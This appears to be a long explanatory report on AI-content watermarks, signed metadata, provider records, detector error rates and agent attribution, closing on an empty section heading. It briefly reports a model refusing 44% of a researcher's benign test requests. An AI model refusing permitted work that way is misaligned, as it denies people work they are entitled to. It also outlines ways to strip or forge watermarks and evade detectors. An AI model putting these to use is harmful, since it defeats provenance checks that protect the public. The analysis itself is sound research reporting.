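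OpenAI is rolling out its own watermark, textGrain, more narrowly. ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex add it for users in the EU, and developers using OpenAI's API can switch it on, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI is adding invisible watermarks to ChatGPT and Codex*. A customer complaint written with ChatGPT in Lyon may therefore carry a watermark that the same complaint written in Chicago lacks.

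TextGrain lets developers decide how much of the model's freedom in choosing words to use for the mark. Its detector has a false positive rate of 1%. Desmarais's *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.’s New Rules* reports that in OpenAI's tests on answers to psychology questions, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) and 95% of 400-token passages. In another evaluation with 400-token passages, replacing a tenth of the words with synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing up to a quarter cut it to 17%. Detection is also less reliable in European languages other than English, for which Lupa.cz's *Nevymahatelné nařízení EU* gives rates of 42% to 69% on unedited text.

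Changing a few words weakens the mark so much because the mark on each token depends on the tokens before it. If the rule uses the four preceding tokens, a position still counts as evidence only if it and those four tokens are all unchanged. Changing a tenth of the tokens at random then leaves about 0.9⁵ = 59% of positions usable, and changing a quarter leaves only 24%. With Kirchenbauer and colleagues' rule, which uses one preceding token, the figures would be 81% and 56%. Using less context therefore makes a mark more resistant to editing, but it also makes the rule easier for outsiders to work out.

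The error rates matter a great deal to anyone judging individual texts. If the kitchenware shop receives 10,000 long complaints, and 500 come from a model that marks its text, a detector with 80% detection and 1% false positives flags 400 of the marked complaints and 95 of the others. About one flag in five is wrong. If editing has cut detection to 17%, the detector flags 85 marked complaints and 95 unmarked ones, so more than half the flags are wrong. Lupa.cz similarly says that text marks can help platforms and researchers measure volumes or find mass campaigns, but will not help a teacher or recruiter with a single document.

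Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, which the French AI company published in December 2026, describes a watermark with detection rates of 91% to 95% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. That false positive rate would reduce the shop's 95 false flags to about 10. The method assigns pseudo-random numbers to the possible tokens and uses them to choose the next one without changing the model's probabilities. A single key would tend to produce the same answer whenever the same prompt came up, so Mistral uses several hidden sets of keys to vary the answers. Detection rates from different companies are hard to compare directly because they depend on the length and subject of the passages.

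### Can outsiders check that a provider marks its text?

A regulator or researcher might want to confirm that a provider marks its text, without relying on the provider's detector. Desyatirikov tried this for Claude in September 2026, using only prompts and responses. The idea is to ask a model many times to choose between four equally suitable words after various short contexts. A secret watermark should bias the choice toward different words in different contexts.

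The published version of this test detected SynthID-Text on a small open model but found no watermark in ten configurations on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic states is watermarked. One possible reason is that SynthID-Text leaves a token unmarked if the same context has already occurred. If the watermarking program also counts contexts in the user's prompt, a test that puts the context in the prompt turns off the watermark it is meant to detect. Desyatirikov showed that this happens on the open model but could not establish whether it happens on Claude.

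A redesigned test found a shift on Fable. The probability of the preferred word varied across contexts by 0.57, compared with 0.07 and 0.12 on two Claude models that Anthropic had not yet listed as marked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and the refusals clustered in certain contexts, which broke the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. An open model without a watermark also showed a shift of the same size in one setting. When Anthropic later marked the two comparison models, one showed a similar pattern without refusals. This makes a watermark the more likely explanation, though the formal result remained inconclusive.

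An outside test that finds no mark is therefore weak evidence that a provider has broken its promise, and a positive result can have other causes. A proper check requires the key or access to a detector. Anthropic offers its text detector in a private preview to regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers, researchers and some others, and OpenAI has started by giving access to approved researchers and expert organisations.

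### Watermarks in images and audio

A picture has much more room for a hidden signal than a paragraph does. One older, simple technique uses a secret pattern that randomly assigns +1 or −1 to each of a million pixels, then brightens the +1 pixels and darkens the −1 pixels by one step on a scale of 256. Nobody will see the difference. To find the mark, a detector multiplies each pixel's brightness by its number in the pattern and adds up the results. The picture's own light and dark areas mostly cancel out, while the million changes all add up in the same direction. If brightness has a standard deviation of 50 steps, the z-score is 1 × √1,000,000 / 50 = 20, far higher than a short text can give.

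Cropping or resizing a picture can defeat this simple mark, because the pixels no longer line up with the pattern. Modern systems instead train an encoder to add the signal and a decoder to find it. Developers can train both on damaged copies so that the encoder learns to put the signal where it will last. For sound, the encoder makes changes too small to hear. Google DeepMind uses such a pair in SynthID for images, video and audio, and designed the mark to survive cropping, compression, filters and screenshots (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining SynthID*). Other researchers train the image model itself to add the mark, or change how it draws a picture from random noise.

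These marks have spread quickly. In May 2026, Google said it had marked more than 100 billion images and videos and the equivalent of 60,000 years of audio, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Eleven Labs, And More To Adopt Google’s SynthID Watermarking Technology* (2026). UNIAN's *Google випустила новий інструмент для виявлення ШІ-контенту* reports that the figures had risen to more than 180 billion and about 240,000 years by October. OpenAI, the voice company ElevenLabs, the Korean internet company Kakao and the chip maker Nvidia announced in May that they would also use SynthID, and Apple plans to add it to its AI features.

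Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, announced a public website where anyone can check a file for these marks. At its launch on October 7, it covered tools from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. The shop could upload the photo of the cracked lid to check whether one of these companies' tools had made or altered it. If the site found no mark, the photo could still be fake, because the customer could have used an image generator that the site doesn't cover.

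*Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector's public site bars bulk queries. A journalist can still check one suspicious picture, but a researcher can't use the site to measure what share of a million product photos came from AI. In May, Google announced a separate detection service for businesses, for uses such as moderating feeds and preventing fraud. How much outsiders can learn about a whole market therefore depends partly on Google's terms for using the detector.

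### Signed metadata

The most widely used standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Its labels are called Content Credentials. When an AI tool produces a picture, it writes a statement that can include which tool made the file, when, and from what earlier files. It also computes a hash, a short string of characters that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the picture. The tool's maker then uses a private cryptographic key to sign the statement and the hash together.

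To check the file, a program recomputes the hash and compares it with the signed one. It confirms the signature with the maker's public key and looks up the maker's certificate to identify the key's owner. If everything matches, the holder of that key made this statement about this file, and nobody has changed the signed parts since. The signature does not prove that the statement is true. It usually gives no information about the user either, because the signer is the company behind the software or camera.

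Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* is a free tool that reads these credentials. A positive result means Claude may have made or processed the file, but it does not show who created the underlying content. The credential contains nothing that identifies the user. If the photo of the cracked lid carried a credential, the customer might have asked Claude to invent the picture or only to convert it to another format.

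Camera makers use the same standard to vouch for real photographs. Google's Pixel 10 was the first phone with Content Credentials built into its camera app, ETV Bharat reports, and Meta has confirmed that Instagram will label pictures that carry a camera's credentials. These credentials could become more useful as AI pictures multiply, since an honest photographer has a reason to keep them. They still would not answer the shop's question, because a camera will also sign a photograph of somebody else's kettle or of a picture on a screen.

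Plain text has nowhere to put a credential, and credentials on other files are easy to lose. Anthropic mentions that this can happen through format conversion, re-saving and screenshots, even when nobody intends to deceive. Social networks typically make smaller copies of a photo that load faster, and the copies have no credential unless the network's software carries it over. Even if the software copies the credential unchanged, the old hash no longer matches the new file. To preserve the information, the network has to read the credential when the photo arrives, then show its own notice or sign a new statement for each copy.

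OpenAI began adding signed C2PA metadata to pictures from its DALL-E 3 image generator in 2024, according to its post about the EU's rules. It has since added other marks and a public checking tool, and now uses SynthID watermarks alongside the metadata for images and audio. A screenshot removes the metadata, but the watermark may still show that the picture came from a participating company.

### The provider's own record

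A provider can leave its outputs unchanged and keep copies of them. When someone submits an item to check, the provider's software searches the copies for a match. Unlike a watermark, this also works for a single line of code or a stock sentence such as "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", although a match on such common material is weak evidence that the item came from the provider's AI.

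The simplest record stores only a hash of each output. It takes little space and does not reveal the text, but changing a single comma prevents a match. To find edited copies, the provider must store the text itself or a numerical summary of its content, and look for entries that are similar enough. False matches then become more likely as the record grows. If two unrelated texts have a one-in-a-billion chance of looking alike and the record holds ten billion texts, a text unrelated to any of them will still match about ten. The provider can require closer matches, but will then miss more edited copies.

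A record can also hold the model version, the time, the account and the prompt, which the other methods usually leave out. If the shop suspected that one customer had produced fifty different complaints, the provider could see whether they all came from the same account. The prompt might also show whether the customer had described a real fault or asked for an invented one. Keeping these details also makes this method the most intrusive, and a provider may decide against it to protect privacy.

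A match shows that the model produced the text, but not necessarily that the model composed it. If someone pastes in their own letter and asks for a copy, the copy goes into the record, so their own letter will match. A watermark would be fainter here, because a model that copies a text has hardly any choice of words. If the person asked for a thorough rewrite instead, the watermark would be strong even though every idea in the letter was their own.

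### How the methods compare

| Method | After editing and copying | Forgery | Main costs | What it can identify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text watermark | Survives copying and some editing of long passages; fades with rewording and translation | Possible, by altering a marked text or learning the rule | Little computing; sometimes lower quality; a key to protect | The provider |
| Image or audio watermark | Designed to survive cropping, compression and screenshots | Possible, for instance when genuine material passes through a marking tool | Little computing; shared detectors | The provider or a group of providers |
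| Signed metadata | Often lost in conversion, re-saving and screenshots | Very hard without the signer's key | Support in every program that handles the file | The tool and the signer |
| Provider's record | Depends on how close a match must be | Hard without using the model itself | Storage, searching and loss of privacy | The model, the account and the time |

Watermarks could in principle also identify the user, but most of those in use show only that the mark is present. Anthropic says that its text mark contains nothing that identifies a user, organisation or conversation, and OpenAI's does not identify users either. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) examines schemes that can tell users apart. Suppose a provider gave each of a million customers their own green-list key. An investigator would have to test a text against every key, and at the usual threshold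 of z = 4 about 30 customers would match by chance. Raising the threshold to roughly 6.5 would bring the risk of any false match back to about three in 100,000, but at a 70% green share the test would then need about 270 tokens instead of 100. Such a mark would work for a long letter, but it would also let the provider trace anything its customers published.

An investigator may have to try several detectors to find the right provider, because each company's detector recognises only the marks it has keys for. If the investigator runs an unmarked text through ten detectors with a false positive rate of 1% each, the chance of at least one false alarm is nearly 10%. A shared detector such as Google's reduces the number of detectors to try. The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) concludes that no marking method for text will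 work across providers unless the providers agree on it with one another and with the authorities.

### Can a mark be permanent?

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that "strong" watermarks are impossible under certain assumptions. The paper calls a watermark strong if nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without noticeably lowering the quality of the output. A "weak" watermark only has to survive specified changes, such as copying and pasting or a limited number of edits.

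The proof assumes that the attacker can judge whether one output is as good a response to the prompt as another. It also assumes that the attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and that a long series of these changes can lead to a wide range of other good outputs. The attacker does not need to have the key or know which watermark the provider uses.

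A detector with a low false positive rate rarely flags unmarked material, so it can recognise only a small fraction of all the good outputs for a given prompt. Someone who moves at random among the good outputs will almost certainly end up with one the detector doesn't recognise. A designer cannot prevent this by making good outputs scarce, because watermarking requires many acceptable alternatives to choose from. If a mathematical question has exactly one correct answer in one standard form, for example, nobody can put a mark in it.

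Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on three text watermarks. The average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for Kirchenbauer and colleagues' scheme, from 8.2 to 1.5 for the second and from 3.5 to 0.7 for the third. All three ended below 1.645, a lenient threshold that allows 5% false positives. A language model rated the attacked texts against the originals on a scale from −1 to +1, and the average scores, between −0.07 and −0.09, favored the originals only slightly. The attack also removed two image watermarks with little loss of quality.

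Zhang and colleagues expect the assumptions to become easier to meet as models improve, because a better model is also a better judge of quality. The result is less damaging when the attacker needs to keep specific content, because the proof guarantees only another output of equal quality, which may differ in meaning. That is enough for a student who needs an essay that earns the same grade or a seller who wants a favourable review, but it may not be enough for a forger who needs a recording of a particular politician saying particular words.

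The theorem also has little bearing on people who don't try to hide anything. Zhang and colleagues see uses for weak marks, such as keeping AI text out of training data and making cheating or misinformation harder. The accuracy of a count of AI material in a market depends on how many people deliberately remove the marks and how many weaken them by ordinary editing. OpenAI's synonym tests suggest that ordinary editing alone could hide much AI text.

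### Forged marks

A forged mark can discredit a genuine item or make a provider look responsible for something its model never wrote. MIT Technology Review's *It's easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text* (2024) reports that researchers tampered with five different green-list watermarks without stealing a key. They prompted the watermarked models many times and used the answers to work out the approximate rules behind the marks.

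A forger can sometimes succeed without learning the rule. The European Commission's study warns that people can edit a marked text without destroying the mark, and so attribute malicious content to the provider. In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' strict scheme, a text of 1,000 tokens still has a z-score of 6.3 after somebody changes 200 of them in the most damaging way. This robustness is useful when a customer tidies up an AI-written complaint. But somebody could also insert a threat into a polite letter from Claude, and the detector would still report Claude's mark even though a person wrote the threat.

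Cryptographic signatures prevent forgery but are easy to remove. Nobody can sign in Anthropic's name without its key, and changing a signed file invalidates the signature, but anyone can make an unsigned copy by taking a screenshot. Researchers have also found ways to hide a signature in the wording of a text, so that anyone can check it but only the key holder can produce it. The European Commission's study finds the same trade-off among methods for marking text, which either withstand editing or resist forgery, and recommends combining the two kinds.

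If a document has both a valid credential and a watermark, a court can rely on the credential to show that the signed content is unchanged. If only the watermark is left, it is a reason to investigate further, perhaps by asking the provider to check its records. A watermark alone should not be enough to find a student guilty of cheating or to blame Anthropic for a threat. Anthropic says that a detected mark is not fully conclusive.

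### Open-weight models

Most text watermarks are part of the program that draws the next token from the model's probabilities, not part of the model itself. When a company runs the model on its own servers, its customers cannot change that program. With an open-weight model, the person who downloads the files also chooses the program. In Desyatirikov's experiments, the same copy of Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, ran with SynthID-Text, with a modified SynthID-Text and with no watermark.

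Signed metadata and output records don't reliably cover models that people run at home. The software that makes a file attaches the credential, and these people can use software that attaches none. The developer never receives their outputs, so it cannot record them. Lupa.cz counts hundreds of freely available models without any marking.

Developers can try to build a watermark into the model itself by training it to prefer the words the watermark would favour. Researchers have shown that a model can learn this preference from another model's watermarked text. The watermark then appears whichever program is used to generate text from the model. But anyone who has the model's files can train it further, and the watermark can fade as a result.

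Companies that host open-weight models can still add marks on their own servers, which would cover customers who rent a model instead of running it themselves. A fraudster who wants to avoid marks can choose a model that has none, so the remaining fraud could become harder to spot as the share of marked material grows. If the toaster review came from a model running on someone's own laptop, the shop would have to judge it by its wording, its timing and the account that posted it.

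## How can unmarked AI material be recognised and counted?

A detector can be used to assess whether an AI made an unmarked item by analysing the item alone. In tests, the best text detectors now rarely flag human writing, but they miss a good deal of AI text that imitates a person's style, and their accuracy varies with the kind of text and with each new model. A flag alone is therefore risky evidence against an author. Detectors are more useful for estimating the amount of AI text in newspapers, in science or on the web, because analysts who know the error rates can correct for them. Analysts can correct counts of AI songs and AI-written code in the same way.

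### How detectors work

Developers train a classifier to tell human texts from AI-made ones by giving it examples of each. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, trained theirs on about 3,200 scientific abstracts and an AI rewrite of each. The classifier gives every new text a score, and the user sets the threshold for flagging it. Nakajima and Mizuno set theirs so that the classifier flagged 1% of a separate set of human abstracts. Developers don't specify which features a classifier should use, so it may respond to features unrelated to authorship. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, found that false positives on web pages clustered within particular sites, probably because the site's template set off the detector.

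Likelihood-based tests need no collection of examples. The tester runs the text through a language model, which gives a probability for each token in view of the tokens before it, and calculates the perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ ln pᵢ),

where T is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability of each one. If the model gave every token a probability of one in four, the perplexity would be 4. At one in twenty, it would be 20. AI text tends to have low perplexity because models mostly choose likely words, but so does plain or formulaic human writing. Binoculars, an openly available test, divides a text's perplexity by its cross-perplexity, which measures how badly one model's predictions match those of a second model. This partly corrects for passages where any writer's next word would be hard to predict.

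### Error rates in independent tests

The research organisation Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on 495 passages of about 500 words that 99 authors had written before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none as AI-written, and Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4%. (Even with no errors in 495 passages, a detector's true false-positive rate could be as high as about 0.6%.) When leading AI models wrote from a short prompt, no detector missed more than two of 297 texts. When the models first read five passages by an author and imitated the style, the detectors missed 10%, 11% and 18%. In scientific writing they missed about a quarter or more.

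Detectors' accuracy also depends on the length of the text. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), which summarises a University of Chicago study by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, reports error rates near zero for Pangram, while an open-source alternative wrongly flagged up to 78% of human text as AI-written. But according to Chicago Booth, all three commercial detectors in that study were less accurate on passages under 50 words, so the kitchenware shop's thirty-word toaster review is too short to judge reliably.

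AI detectors can also flag text that a person wrote and an AI only edited. For *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had an AI model improve the prose of 642 published abstracts. The detector Pangram flagged 64% of the improved versions of abstracts from 2013–15, and GPTZero flagged 38%, although neither had flagged any of the originals. The flags correctly show that an AI changed the wording, but not that it did the research or the thinking. Karr and colleagues also found that software sold to disguise AI text evaded both detectors almost completely.

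Some detectors label texts "mixed" when they judge them to be partly human, and counting that label as AI use can cause more false alarms. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on university applications from before ChatGPT. Both had low false positive rates for their "AI" label, but the rates rose when "mixed" also counted as AI use. The rates were higher still for whole applications, because each applicant submits several essays and any of them can cause a false alarm.

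People writing in a second language have had particular reason to distrust AI detectors. In a 2023 test of seven detectors, one flagged nearly 98% of English exam essays by Chinese students as AI-generated, according to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025). The detection company Turnitin later reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026).

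Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 freely available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to an editing company between 2018 and 2022. One detector, Binoculars, flagged almost none of them as AI-written, while four simple probability tests flagged more than 99%. All the detectors ran at default settings, and a different threshold would presumably have reduced the highest rates. Corrections by the company's human editors raised one detector's false positive rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%, although the author and the content stayed the same. One of the three researchers works for the editing company. The study has no comparison group of native speakers, so it shows that these detectors react to style but doesn't measure how much worse second-language writers fare.

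### One author or ten thousand texts

Suppose a council receives 10,000 long complaints, of which AI wrote 200. Its detector catches 95% of AI texts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It therefore flags 190 AI complaints and 98 of the 9,800 human ones. About 34% of the 288 flagged complaints are human, despite the low false positive rate, because human complaints outnumber AI ones 49 to 1.

The council can still work out how much of its mail comes from AI. If p is the true share of AI texts, s the share of them that the detector catches and e its false positive rate, the flagged share is

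f = s × p + e × (1 − p).

Solving for p gives

p = (f − e) / (s − e) = (0.0288 − 0.01) / (0.95 − 0.01) = 2%.

The council now has the right total but does not know which 200 complaints make it up. Chance adds some error to the estimate, usually no more than about 0.35 percentage points with 10,000 complaints and about 1.1 points with 1,000.

Misjudging a detector's error rates distorts the estimate more than a small sample does. If the detector flags 2% of human-written complaints rather than the assumed 1%, it will flag 386 complaints in total, and the council will report an AI share of 3% instead of 2%. Collecting more complaints would not correct this. A detector too unreliable to justify accusing one author can still be used to estimate the AI share of a whole body of text, but only if analysts know its error rates and those rates stay stable.

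A better detector would also make judgments about individual complaints more reliable. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 5,000 human-written abstracts from a scientific journal through Pangram, which flagged one as AI-written. At that rate, the council would wrongly flag about two of its 9,800 human-written complaints. But the abstracts were polished scientific prose from before 2019, and the council has no grounds to assume the same rate for complaints about bins.

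### False accusations

Orion Newby, a student at Adelphi University, received no marks for an essay after Turnitin's software rated it 100% likely to be AI-written. He said he had spent hours writing it. According to Dagens PS's *Skolan sade att jag AI-fuskade*, a Swedish summary of reporting by The Times, the university found that he had broken its honesty rules and refused to show him the evidence. His family spent more than $100,000 on a lawsuit, and a judge ruled for him in January 2026. Dagens PS calls this the first known case of a student successfully suing a university over such an accusation. Vanderbilt, Yale and Johns Hopkins now bar teachers from using detectors as evidence of cheating.

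Newby is neurodivergent, and *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* mentions anecdotal evidence that both people and detectors mistake autistic writing for AI. In a University of Michigan case, the alleged mistake was mainly an instructor's. A student with an anxiety disorder and obsessive-compulsive disorder sued after the instructor accused her three times of using AI, which she denies. CBS News' *University of Michigan student accused of AI using suing school* reports her claim that the instructor relied on subjective impressions of her style and compared her work with AI texts generated from her own outlines. The university put her on probation, and a missing grade blocked her graduation. Her clinicians had warned that a formal tone and meticulous structure could be signs of her conditions, according to The Independent's *Michigan student accused of AI-generating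 papers sues for disability discrimination*. Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026) adds that she cannot sue under a pseudonym, so she has to link her name to the accusation publicly to contest it in court.

Accusations of AI use can harm authors even when nobody establishes whether they are true. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review days after the award, because a journalist reported that a commercial AI detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denied using AI, and the organisers had reached no conclusion when Visokay and colleagues described the case.

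Institutions also act on detector scores in bulk. Nakajima and Mizuno report that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, screened one of its tracks with Pangram in 2026 and rejected 178 submissions without review, 18.4% of the total. If the false positive rate was one in 5,000, the conference probably rejected no human-written papers, but at 1% it would have rejected about eight.

### Estimating a share without judging any text

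Analysts can also estimate the AI share of a collection without classifying individual documents. Suppose a word occurs in 10% of human complaints, 40% of AI complaints, and 16% of this year's complaints. The same equation gives an AI share of (0.16 − 0.10) / (0.40 − 0.10) = 20%. One word is poor evidence, since its frequency may change for other reasons, so researchers combine many words and look for the AI share that best fits all their frequencies. They take the human frequencies from texts written before ChatGPT, and the AI frequencies from texts they ask a model to write.

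Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, applied a method of this kind to four collections:

| Material | Size of collection | Estimated share of AI-written or AI-modified text |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints to the US consumer finance regulator | 687,241 | 17.7% in August 2024 |
| Company press releases | 537,413 | 23.8% on one distribution service and about 16% on another in September 2024 |
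| LinkedIn job advertisements | 304.3 million | 3–4% overall and just under 10% at small firms in October 2023 |
| United Nations press releases | 15,919 | 13.7% in the third quarter of 2024 |

The method estimated an AI share of 1.5% for complaints written before ChatGPT, when the true share must have been close to zero. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a test on complaints with a known AI share, in which the method estimated 1.8% where the true share was zero and 4.6% where it was 2.5%. An error of two points matters little when the estimate is 18%, but if the estimate for job advertisements has a similar error, it could account for half of the overall figure.

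Complaints from areas with fewer graduates contained more AI text (19.9%) than those from areas with more graduates (17.4%). This fits the idea that AI helps people who had found it hard to complain in writing, though area-level figures cannot show who wrote each complaint.

The choice of AI sample texts also affects the result. Two teams used this approach on the same computer science abstracts from early 2024. One arrived at 35% and the other at 18%, because they produced the AI texts with different prompts and models (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026, *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*).

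### Newspapers, web pages and scientific papers

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran the Pangram detector on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram labelled 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed. The combined share was 9.3% at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones. Opinion pieces in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal* were about six times as likely to be flagged as the same papers' news articles, and guest contributors accounted for much of this. Russell and colleagues also examined 200 flagged articles from different newspapers and found that 193 contained no disclosure of AI use.

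Some of these researchers work for Pangram, so its accuracy needs an independent check. In their test, it flagged 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, or 0.1%. On a sample of 1,000 articles, GPTZero gave the same label to 98% of the articles Pangram labelled human and 78% of those it labelled AI. False positives can therefore explain very little of the 9%. That figure is not corrected for missed articles, and if Pangram detected only 80% of AI text, the true share would be about 11%.

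Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, covering January 2019 to August 2026. They scored every page with an open version of Pangram and the English-language ones with Binoculars too. Both detectors' thresholds were meant to give 1% false positives. The researchers checked this on pages from before 2022, almost none of which can have contained AI text. The open Pangram model flagged 4.5% of these pages when they were in English alone and 28.5% when they combined English with another language. Both rates are well above 1%, so the raw counts had to be corrected for false positives.

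After correcting for such errors by language, length and type of site, they estimate that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026.

| Pages in August 2026 | Estimated share with AI text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |
| Most widely linked sites | 11.6% |
| Least linked sites | 27.5% |

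The estimate covers pages with at least 500 characters of text that Common Crawl can reach. It excludes most large social media platforms and does not measure individual posts or product reviews. The figure for pages without English is less reliable, because the detector caught only 36% of non-English AI texts in a benchmark that omitted many languages. Visokay and colleagues put the overall share between 22.9% and 24.4%, but this range depends on their assumptions about how well the detectors work on recent pages.

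Holzwarth and colleagues estimated AI use in 1.19 million open-access biomedical papers by tracking 379 words that had become suspiciously common, such as "delves", "potential" and "these". They projected each word's frequency from its 2018–2022 trend and compared the projection with actual use. In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, against a projected 33%. If every AI-assisted abstract contained the word, the AI share would be (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 25%. Some surely don't, so the true share must be higher.

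Holzwarth and colleagues then looked for any word from a larger set, chosen so that nearly every AI-assisted paper would contain at least one. This raised the estimate to 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) had earlier established a minimum of 13.5% for abstracts in 2024. The newer method gives 31% for that year.

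The 89% is the share of papers in which AI helped with any of the writing, perhaps by polishing one paragraph. In random extracts of equal length, the December share was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections. Such a high figure is more believable because over 70% of researchers in a publisher's mid-2025 survey reported using AI for writing.

### When models and human style change

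These estimates depend on error rates that can change suddenly. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite scientific abstracts, then trained detectors on rewrites by each company's earlier models and tested them on rewrites by its next model. The detectors caught at least 85% of the rewrites for 18 of the 20 models with a predecessor. They caught only 26.6% of GPT-5's rewrites and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta, although they had caught over 99% for Muse-Glimmer's predecessor. Commercial detectors have the same weakness. Pangram missed 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, compared with 6.5% of GPT-5's.

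If everyone who used AI to complain to the council switched to a model like Muse-Glimmer, the detector in the example might flag about 106 complaints instead of 288. The council would then calculate an AI share of 0.06%, although the true share would still be 2%.

Retraining detectors helps, but with a trade-off between missing AI text and flagging human text. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors side by side, one for each model. Together, the detectors caught at least 98.6% of every model's rewrites but also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

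Analysts can measure the catch rate for a new model by generating sample texts with it, but they also need to know which models people use and how much people edit the output. Few analysts have that information. Liang and colleagues saw AI use level off by 2024, but could not tell whether people had stopped adopting it or newer models had become harder to recognise. The same difficulty affects the web study, which found faster growth after January 2025. Visokay and colleagues assume that the catch rate changed at most once after 2021. If recent models are easier to catch than that assumption allows, some of the measured acceleration is not real.

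Human style is harder to recheck. Researchers can be confident that texts from before 2022 are human, but those texts become a less reliable guide each year to how people write now. Some people pick up words that AI uses often, which would make an analyst overestimate AI use, while others avoid those words for fear of being suspected of using AI. Holzwarth and colleagues think both effects are smaller and slower than the effect of AI editing, but they don't know which of the two is stronger.

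As human and AI writing grow more alike, the catch rate and the false positive rate get closer, and the corrected estimate becomes more sensitive to errors in the flagged share. An error of one percentage point in that share changes the estimate by about one point when the rates are 95% and 1%, but by ten points when they are 30% and 20%. If the rates were equal, the flagged share would be the same at any level of AI use.

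### Which model wrote it?

It is harder to tell from text alone which model was used than whether an AI was involved. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 detectors, each trained on text from a single model, and tested each one on rewrites by the other models. A detector trained on a November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Meta's Llama 3.3, a model of about the same age. One trained on GPT-4 caught only 0.2% of those by GPT-5.4, although both models come from OpenAI. Detectors worked best on models with vocabularies similar to that of the model they were trained on, and these were often from the same generation rather than the same company.

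A match with one of these detectors might therefore help an investigator guess roughly when someone generated a text, but it would be poor evidence of which company's model they used. Nakajima and Mizuno trained their detectors to separate AI from human writing, so a classifier trained to tell models apart might do better. It would still have to handle heavily edited texts and models its developers had never seen.

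## How can an AI agent be tied to a responsible person?

The people who run an AI agent can give it credentials in advance that lead to a responsible person or company, which a detector cannot identify from the wording of a message. These credentials can show which service an order came from, how much the buyer allowed the agent to spend, and which other agents handled the task. The cryptography works, but as of late 2026 most of the payment schemes that use it are still in trials, and no widely deployed standard records how authority passes through a chain of agents. Valid credentials also cannot show whether somebody has hijacked the agent.

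### What the other side can learn

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, divide the tools for attribution into identity binding, certification and agent identifiers.

Identity binding links an agent, or something it did, to a legally recognised person or company. Somebody first verifies the person's identity, as a bank does when it opens an account, and then connects that identity to an agent instance or a particular action. The kitchenware shop then has someone to pursue if an order goes wrong, even if an intermediary keeps the name private until a court asks for it. Chan and colleagues compare binding to number plates, which connect cars to drivers through a registry. The identified person may bear only part of the responsibility. An employee may run the agent while a manager reviews its actions, and their employer may be responsible for both.

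Certification covers claims about how an agent works, such as which tools it can use, how much it may do without approval, or whether it deletes confidential information after use. A certificate helps the shop decide whether to deal with an agent, but it does not identify anyone the shop could sue. Many useful claims are also hard to verify. Nobody can yet guarantee that an agent will never break a given rule, and a claim about future behaviour becomes less reliable the longer the agent runs. Certifiers can also be careless. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites, often without checking their policies. A 2009 analysis found that sites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

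An agent identifier is a unique label for one agent instance, cryptographically protected against imitation. It can carry certificates and bound identities. A shop can use the identifier to recognise an instance that comes back, or to block that instance alone. If an agent sends bad orders to ten shops, investigators can see that the orders came from the same source. Ordinary login tokens don't allow this because each shop issues its own, and they don't connect a helper agent to the agent that created it. However, thieves can steal identifiers, and attackers can use them to pick out valuable targets. Identifiers are also of little use until many shops recognise them.

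### A purchase of up to $200

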